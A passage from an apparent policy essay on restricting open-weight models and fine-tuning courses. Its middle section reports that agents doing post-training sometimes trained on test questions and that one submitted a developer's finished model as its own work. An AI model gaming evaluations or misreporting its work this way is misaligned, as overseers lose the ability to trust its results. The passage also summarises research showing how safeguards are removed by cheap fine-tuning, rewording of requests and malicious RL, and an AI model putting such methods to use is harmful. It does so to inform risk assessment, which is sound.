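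Such a ban could take several forms. The Commerce Department could add Chinese developers to its Entity List of foreign organizations subject to trade restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE, this would effectively stop US companies from using their models without a license. The Treasury could impose sanctions, or the government could stop its own agencies from buying the models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said that some Chinese companies seemed certain to be added to the list. By mid-October, none had been added because of their models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which instead described procurement bans and technical defenses against copying. These measures may protect government systems and American companies' investments, but they do little to stop a private person from fine-tuning a model.

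Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a broader ban on dangerous models could still work. Most people would have to download the parameters from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach them all. The article compares the ban to gun control, which many governments enforce with good results even though some criminals get guns. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

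This argument is convincing for the largest models, which need specialized hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, and few people could run it at home. The argument is less convincing for models small enough for a personal device, which people can share on a memory stick. Controlling models still makes more sense than controlling lessons, because lessons are easier to copy. A five-megabyte textbook is 100,000 times smaller than the trillion-parameter model and needs no special hardware, so if copying defeats controls on models, it will defeat controls on lessons sooner.

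The effect on sovereignty depends on who loses access. In his blog post *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert defends open weights partly because organizations should be able to control their own infrastructure and data. An American ban on Chinese models would make US businesses more dependent on closed American models, while businesses elsewhere could keep using the Chinese ones. A licensing system would also raise legal problems. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) wants any such system to include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

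Controls on release can be worthwhile even when older models can no longer be recalled, because they apply to the next model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, as Hedlin reports. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a lag of about six months as time to discover a danger in closed models and prepare for it. Six months may be enough to fix a known software flaw or postpone a release, but it is little time to pass a law or develop a vaccine. The lag helps only if the closed models' developers look for the danger and tell others what they find. Eventually, developers might train models whose safeguards survive further training, which would make a public copy less dangerous.

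Some people would still get past every control. In an invented group of 100 people who want a model without safeguards so they can commit fraud, 70 would only download a finished one, 20 would use a fine-tuning service and ten could train one at home. Strict hosting sites and services could obstruct up to 90 of them, while a restriction on courses would not affect the 70 who download. But if the finished models disappeared, some of those 70 might decide to learn fine-tuning, and an open course would then matter more to them. How many succeeded would depend on how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards without expert help.

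## How much skill it takes to remove a model's safeguards

Since 2023, researchers have found that removing a model's safeguards takes little data and little money, and that people sometimes do it by accident. These findings count against the case for restriction, which depends on a lack of skill holding some attackers back and a course getting them past it.

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. A policy brief on their work, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), reports that training on ten harmful examples made both models answer most harmful requests. On OpenAI's service, the training cost less than $0.20. The models also began helping with kinds of harm not in the examples. The researchers concluded that the training had stopped the models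 from refusing without teaching them anything new.

They also found that training data that passed content filters could still remove safeguards, so a company that screens its customers' files can miss an attack. Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content weakened both models' safeguards too, though by less. Stanford HAI therefore advised policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed, because a closed model that customers can fine-tune carries a risk much closer to that of an open one.

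### Safeguards lost by accident

Developers have had three years to strengthen safeguards, but harmless fine-tuning still breaks them, at least in small and mid-size models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on 100 ordinary examples. The share of harmful requests the models complied with in a standard test rose from between 0% and 7% to between 60% and 86%. Extra safety training beforehand didn't help much. A version of the larger model trained on about 10,000 additional examples of refusals still went from 0% to 60%.

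The models could still distinguish harmful requests after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues traced the signals inside one of them and found that the tendency to refuse still built up from layer to layer, but a stronger tendency to comply now overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the damaged one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. Training on ten safety examples also brought harmful compliance back to 0% after the short training run, and 50 were enough after a run with 5,000 ordinary examples. Such repairs help a hospital or small firm that tests its model after fine-tuning, but they don't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

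The same experiments suggest that removing refusals without making the model less capable still takes skill. Careless training left the larger model rarely refusing, but it also lowered the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 69% to 55% after the 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000. Guessing would earn about 25%. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which changes far fewer parameters, kept the score at 68% after 100 examples but also kept most of the refusals. Across six versions of the two models, harmful compliance with the lighter method was at most 25% after 100 examples, though it was as high as 59% after 5,000.

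Anyone who fine-tunes a model can damage its safeguards without meaning to, but a person who wants a model that is both compliant and capable has to avoid ruining it, and general courses teach how. Supporters of restriction could fairly say that a course improves the result even if people don't need one to remove the safeguards.

The filters that companies place around their models can fail in the same way. One such filter is a guard model, a separate model that screens requests before they reach the main one. Companies often fine-tune guard models for a particular field, such as medicine or law. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that refusals fell to 0% after this kind of fine-tuning, even though the training material was entirely harmless. Protecting the relevant parts of the model during training brought refusals back up to 75%.

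By contrast, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the effects of safety training may last when developers go on to train a model for helpfulness. It tested four open-weight models, with between seven and 14 billion parameters, as agents that act through software tools, and scored safety and helpfulness separately. Most earlier studies tested whether a model would comply with a harmful request in a conversation, but an agent can also do damage by acting too hastily on a harmless request. These two kinds of safety may respond differently to further training, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues.

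Service providers can also reduce the damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the damage as forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill (refusing) while it learns a new one. It borrows remedies from continual learning, the study of how a model can take on new tasks without losing earlier ones. The most successful remedy stores some safety examples with the original model's outputs for them, then penalizes the model for departing from those outputs while it trains on a customer's data. In tests with three model families and three tasks, the continual-learning methods left models less willing to help with harmful requests than standard fine-tuning did, even when the customer's data contained some harmful examples. But as with other checks on fine-tuning services, someone who trains a downloaded copy doesn't have to use these methods.

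All of these experiments used fairly small models, and Guo and colleagues say they do not know whether the largest ones are equally fragile. Experienced researchers ran all of the experiments, so the results are clearer evidence that removing safeguards takes little data and money than that it takes little skill. The accidental cases are the best evidence on skill, because someone who removes safeguards without meaning to is unlikely to have needed instruction in how to do it.

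### What the reward does

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that RL training with very little data had removed the safeguards from 15 open-weight models. This seems to contradict *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which had found a few months earlier that RL could leave safeguards almost untouched.

Cho and colleagues studied reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics and programming tasks, where software can check the answers. They compared Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters before and after training, using 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets that covered hate speech, controversial subjects, physical danger and other harms. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on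 mathematics.

The average makes RL look slightly better than it was. Two of the six RL runs started from a specialized mathematics model with weak safeguards, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest test set. Those two runs account for the whole improvement on that set. The other four runs made the model worse, by 0.6 to 5.8 points.

RL still weakened safeguards less in a closer comparison. One of the 32-billion-parameter models originally gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests in the largest set. RL raised this to 15.7%, while two supervised versions of the same model reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Other teams had made the supervised versions with different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

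Cho and colleagues also offer a theory that reconciles their result with Microsoft's. Let *s* be the probability that a given kind of answer is safe, and let *w* be a weight that grows with its expected reward. If training reaches its optimum, their model implies that the average safety of the answers changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathrm{E}[w]}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures whether safe answers tend to earn higher or lower rewards. The denominator is the average weight. Both refer to the answers the model gave before training.

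Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers have a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of 1, and that the training algorithm stays the same throughout. If 90% of the answers in each half are safe, the reward is unrelated to safety, so the covariance is zero and the model remains 90% safe. If instead 80% of the high-weight answers and all of the low-weight answers are safe, the model still starts out 90% safe, but training shifts it toward the high-weight answers and safety falls to 85%.

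A reward for correct sums has little to do with safety, which fits the small changes Cho and colleagues measured. A reward that is usually higher for unsafe answers will weaken the safeguards. The theory assumes that the trainer keeps the optional penalty for drift, but it still explains why RL is neither safe nor dangerous in general.

More recent work on reasoning models shows how much results can vary. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared published versions of OLMo 3, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. The base model, from before any fine-tuning, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one test. Its developers had also released several versions trained from that base with RL for different purposes:

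| Purpose of the RL training | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 10.3% |
| A mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
| Programming | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General use | 55.7% |

Four of the five versions were safer than the base model in this test, and one was clearly less safe. Latif and colleagues caution that the versions differed in training data as well as objectives, so the table can't isolate the effect of the reward. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL inherently makes a model unsafe.

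Training a model for a harmless purpose may also make it less safe. Latif and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, which have a switch that makes them reason at length before answering. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, without any change to the parameters. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest model, though the latter increase was not statistically clear. A student who trains a model to reason more could therefore make it less safe, even with a legitimate grader.

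Some people won't need to learn fine-tuning to get past a model's safeguards. When Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 different styles, one small model's compliance rose from 13.1% to 91.5% with the most effective style. That result is a worst case for a weak model and is little evidence about the best closed models, but rewording gives an attacker with an ordinary open-weight model another way around its refusals.

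A rule aimed specifically at RL lessons would be badly targeted, because the 2023 experiments removed safeguards without RL, and supervised fine-tuning is easier to learn.

### Agents that run the training

A fine-tuning course teaches people to prepare data, write training code and fix it when it breaks. AI agents can now do much of this unaided. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a newly trained base model into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small base model, a test on which to improve its score, internet access and ten hours on a single high-end processor, but no starter code, training data or suggested strategy.

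In March 2026 the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score across seven tests from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own finished versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Part of the agent's gain was easy to get, since showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their score to 18.1%. But agents did better on narrow tasks. One trained Google's Gemma model to score 89% on a test of giving correctly formatted commands to other software, while Google's own version scored 67%.

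The logs show that an agent can do much of what a course teaches. In one test, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to program. It searched the web for data, wrote a script to train the model and started a run that was far too slow. It then used less data, tried again and fixed an error in the finished model's files. After nine hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's fees were $4.62, and Rank and colleagues estimate that renting the processor for a job of this kind costs no more than about $30.

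All of these agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only those built on Claude models tried GRPO, an RL method, and always as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 3%. In *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, Chen, Yang and colleagues have since designed six tasks to test whether agents can build complete RL systems, because agents could score well on earlier benchmarks with supervised fine-tuning alone. In early 2026, then, an agent was a better substitute for an introductory course on supervised fine-tuning than for an RL course.

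Agents have improved quickly since then. In June, *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) described a system that fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human involvement. It scored 0.86 in a public reasoning competition, where the best human entry scored 0.87. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0% on PostTrainBench, up from the 23.2% of eight months earlier. Other researchers are building practice tasks to teach future models this work during training (*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, 2026).

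TrainExplorer runs on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It beat an agent built on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 36.2%. A company can block jobs that remove safeguards when it hosts the agent, but not when someone runs the agent from downloaded parameters.

None of these benchmarks tested whether an agent could remove a model's refusals. But fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples can destroy refusals by accident, and raising a model's scores in science or programming looks harder than that, so the agents probably have the technical ability already. The benchmarks also don't measure how often the agents would agree to use it.

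A novice who relies on an agent also has to trust its work. A checking program flagged Opus 4.6 for training on test questions or similar violations in 12 of 84 runs. Another agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model as its own. Someone who couldn't read the code might be fooled by a high score. Refusals are much easier to check, because the user can just ask the model a question and see whether it answers.

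Public instruction has contributed to the agents' skill. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents find supervised fine-tuning easy because it is so common on the internet, and therefore in their training data. The agents in *TrainExplorer* plan their work with a library of more than 300 research papers. In a test on one small model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage. This suggests that written knowledge helps agents, although some of the difference may come from planning itself.

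This gives supporters of restriction a new argument, because a lesson could help attackers who never read it if the agents they use have learned from it. The argument is strongest for a new technique that no agent has learned yet, and weak for another introduction to GRPO, since agents have already learned from the existing ones.

### A hypothetical thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people want a model without safeguards. In this invented example, 900 can download one that someone else has modified, which is plausible given the thousands of such models on Hugging Face. Another 90 can make their own by following existing guides. The remaining ten would succeed only with a new course. If the teacher doesn't publish it, those ten people, or 1% of the total, fail.

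The result changes if hosting sites remove the modified models. The 900 people who would have downloaded one must then learn to make it, find help or give up. How much the course matters depends on what they do:

| Situation | Download a model | Use existing guides | Use an AI agent | Need the new course | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads available | 900 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Downloads removed, everyone keeps trying | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
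| Downloads removed, half of the 900 give up | 0 | 360 | 0 | 190 | 450 |
| The same, with capable agents | 0 | 360 | 152 | 38 | 450 |

The second row assumes that the 900 are as able as everyone else, so nine in ten can manage with existing guides. That is probably too generous, because many people download a finished model because they couldn't make one. In the third row, 450 of them give up, 270 manage with existing guides and 180 need the course. With the original ten, that makes 190 people who need the course, more than a third of the 550 who would succeed if it were available.

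This gives some support to the case for restriction. The course made the difference for ten people while downloads were easy to find and for 190 once they were gone, so controlling models effectively would make it more worthwhile to control lessons. But the takedowns alone stopped 450 people, more than twice as many as withholding the course would. And 360 people would still succeed with existing guides, unless someone removed those too.

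In the last row, agents do the work for 152 of the 190 people who would otherwise have needed the course, leaving 38 who still do. Agents might also help some of the 450 who had given up, which would undo part of the takedowns' effect. If companies made their agents refuse such jobs, some of the 152 would need the course again, but those who could run an open-weight agent would not.

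## Whether a model without safeguards makes serious harm easier

Removing a model's refusals makes it answer any request, but its answers may be poor. The chance that a harmful request gets a useful answer is the chance that the model answers at all, multiplied by the chance that the answer is good enough to act on. Suppose two models each answer 10% of harmful requests. The weaker model's answers are useful 5% of the time, so removing its refusals raises the overall rate of useful answers from 0.5% to 5%. The stronger model's answers are useful 60% of the time, so its overall rate rises from 6% to 60%.

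An attacker who has only the weaker model could try to improve its answers with further training. In 2025, OpenAI tested how much such training could improve a model's answers.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) thought this missed the main danger, because a determined attacker would change the model first. So before the release they took the attacker's role and trained the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

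They chose biology and cybersecurity, two of the three fields that OpenAI's safety policy tracks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level there and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that. They assumed an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good RL software, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models with the RL software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

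Wallace and colleagues easily cut the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then used RL to raise its skill in each field and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and, in biology, with three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level its policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

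The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the human experts. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on all the others. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of biotechnology, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

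The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but an existing open model already came close to the ordinary gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Other methods added at most four percentage points. In simulated networks, which require a sequence of steps to attack, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The original model had never refused these tests, so refusals had not been lowering its scores. It mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

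OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, even after OpenAI applied its best training methods. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Like critics of marginal-risk reasoning, they also worry that many releases, each adding little risk, could together become dangerous.

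### What an RL course could add

Adding a skill to a model takes much more than removing its refusals. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend, more than five million times what it cost to remove a model's refusals in the 2023 experiments. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an assumption about what an attacker could afford and the second is a price. Adding a skill also requires specialist data and a suitable grader. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

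Teaching advanced RL therefore matters more for malicious fine-tuning than for safeguard removal. Someone attempting malicious fine-tuning would need to know how to design a reward and how to tell when a training run has gone wrong. But a group that could afford the data, expert judgment and computers could probably also hire someone who already knew RL.

The gpt-oss results also give little support to the idea that attackers are held back by a lack of RL skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from the model's web browsing. In cybersecurity, some of the world's most experienced RL engineers achieved almost no improvement. RL might still be able to add dangerous skills, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with RL before the experiment and may have used up the easy gains.

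Wallace and colleagues published a general account of their work but kept the modified models private. They reasoned that the value of openness outweighed the small amount of help the account would give an attacker.

### Open models a year later

In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attacks without hints. A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete, working attacks on software without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

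Fasano and colleagues published their findings through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the research group Epoch AI has also found that GLM-5.3 is effective at attacking software. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix some time before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks during this interval on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Just loading a web page could have exposed a user's files and saved passwords to the attacker.

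GLM-5.3 already had these skills when people downloaded it. After a year of ordinary progress, open models had an ability that OpenAI's specialists could not train into gpt-oss. An attacker who wanted a better hacking model might have done better to wait for the next release than to study advanced RL. This weakens the case for restricting advanced courses and strengthens the case for controlling releases. It also makes removing safeguards more serious, because open models are becoming more like the stronger of the two imaginary models.

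These experiments measured what models can do alone, but not how much more a particular person could do with a model's help. To measure that, researchers have to give the model to some people and not to others.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind was in biology, where an attacker also needs practical laboratory skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy,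 and measuring RNA.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use ordinary internet resources. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial came fairly close to testing models with weakened safeguards. The participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

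The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

The AI users did somewhat better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled the five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. If success were 1.4 times as likely, ten successes per thousand attempts would become 14. That increase is modest for a student's laboratory work, but it would matter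 if each success could kill many people.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes among the AI users would have put their group ahead.

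The tasks also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### What has changed since the trial

The trial's age is a larger problem. Its participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. They may have done poorly because the advice was bad, or because written advice can't replace laboratory skill. Much stronger models might fix the bad advice but not the lack of laboratory skill.

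Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate these explanations by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 AI users were counted as having asked for the right materials in the DNA task, but only 12 (21%) completed it, which seemed to show that most people failed at the hands-on lab work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

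The models had often given the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift (the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task). Even with better advice, some people who chose the wrong DNA might have failed at the lab work, and only another trial could show how many novices would now succeed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience offers little protection in any case, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

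Companies' own assessments have also become more worrying. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that its Fable 5 model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Anthropic has a commercial reason to present its models as powerful, but the assessment also gave it a reason to restrict a product that customers were paying for. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. By August 2026, its refined filters blocked about 85% fewer requests but still sent questions about virology and other dual-use research to a less capable model.

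The 2025 trial is therefore decent evidence that that summer's models did not turn many novices into competent virologists. It can't support the claim that a late-2026 model with its refusals removed would help novices as little.

### Misuse that a company could see

Experiments can't show whether people with harmful aims actually use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state agents, spyware sellers, fraudsters and political activists.

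In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude to automate much of its work, including rewriting its malware whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. In another case, criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

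Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because individuals can now run campaigns that recently needed many skilled people. These cases are strong evidence that criminals and spies find AI useful, but weaker evidence of how much it helps them, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done without it. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, and outsiders can't check its account.

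The evidence in biology is harder to interpret. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, describes someone who asked Claude for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Many scientists could make the same request innocently. Anthropic became suspicious partly because the application named a particular institution, which Anthropic did not identify publicly, and said it was banning the accounts involved. The case shows possible intent, but not that anyone came closer to making a weapon.

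All of these people used models that Anthropic hosts, so the company could examine their requests, close their accounts and pass information to the authorities. It sometimes did so only after serious harm had occurred. One group of criminals used a stolen customer key for about three weeks to attack more organizations. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company could have watched the requests or closed an account.

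The cyber attackers also managed without Anthropic's strongest models, using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus instead. By June 2026, an open-weight model had roughly matched the version of Opus released that February on a range of hacking tasks. Criminals who lose access to Claude may therefore be able to switch to an open-weight model without learning to fine-tune.

### How far open models are behind

That comparison comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months from tests of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The tests included 70 separate hacking tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

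The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open model in cybersecurity, according to Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives estimates of general ability that combine results from many tests.

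| Source | Ability | Date of estimate | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

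The estimates use different tests, so the table can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Each estimate could also be too high or too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

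A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same amount of use would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

People draw different conclusions from a lag of a few months. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security" and notes that at least seven Chinese developers now release capable open-weight models. For those who share this concern, a few months is very little time. Supporters of open models can reply that defenders can use those months to prepare, provided they have access to the best closed models. AISI sees both the benefits and the danger, and describes the time to prepare as short.

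Z.ai tried to give defenders a little more time. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company published GLM-5.3's parameters only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. The article concludes that the model made both sides of the debate more credible, because it was capable enough to justify the worry and its developer had shown some restraint.

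Much less is public about how far open models lag in biology, where the harm could be greatest. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities. If an open-weight model reached Fable 5's level in biology, nobody could force its users to keep a filter like the one Anthropic applies. Anyone who wanted to misuse it would only have to remove its refusals, which takes little skill, so an advanced RL course would make little difference to them. The course would matter more in the months before such a release, to someone trying to train a weaker open model up to that level. OpenAI's specialists attempted something similar with gpt-oss, and their model still fell short of o3 on most of their own tests.

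## Whether open teaching helps defenders more than attackers

An RL course that could help someone train a weaker open model to a dangerous level would also reach people who test models, repair safeguards and build filters. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain. It is about AI research papers and was written after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but its questions apply equally well to lessons.

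They count only effects on security, leaving out scientific progress, economic growth and the other benefits of openness. A lesson could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### What each side gains

To assess how much a publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. They also consider whether attackers could use it, which depends on whether they would read and understand the publication and whether it contains everything they need or only part of it. Knowledge meant for defense can also help an attacker, as when the design of a detection system helps someone evade it.

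The same two considerations apply to defenders, along with three more: whether publication draws more people into looking for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can be spread. The last depends on whether one company can apply the solution for everyone or millions of people have to act. Publishing a warning is also more useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses than when the misuse is obvious.

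People of middling skill gain most from a publication. Let *d* be the probability that someone would get the knowledge without it, and *a* the probability that they could use the knowledge once they had it. If the two are independent, publication raises their chance of success by

$$a(1 - d)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice would never find a method alone and would have a 5% chance of using it successfully once shown it. Publishing the method raises the novice's chance of success by five percentage points. An expert who could certainly use the method, but had a 95% chance of finding it anyway, also gains five points. Someone in between, with a 60% chance of using the method once they know it and a 20% chance of finding it alone, gains 48 points. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

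Who benefits from a publication depends on what it contains. A new scientific idea helps capable people who would not have thought of it. Code helps less capable people, since experts can often write their own from the paper. Trained parameters help people who can't afford the training.

AI agents have probably changed who gains most from publication since 2020. An agent that writes and runs code makes published knowledge easier to use, but it also makes that knowledge easier to find without a new publication. If an agent gave the novice a 45% chance of finding the method and a 50% chance of using it once found, publication would add 27.5 percentage points to the novice's chance of success. If it gave the person in the middle chances of 80% and 90%, publication would add only 18 points. In this example, publication now helps the novice most, though the largest gain is smaller than before.

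### Why software flaws are different

Computer security researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software maker privately and publish later. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this often favors defense because attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, and the maker can often fix it within weeks. The fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

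People who wanted to publish language models in 2019 borrowed this reasoning. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, criticized OpenAI's delay in releasing the model, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

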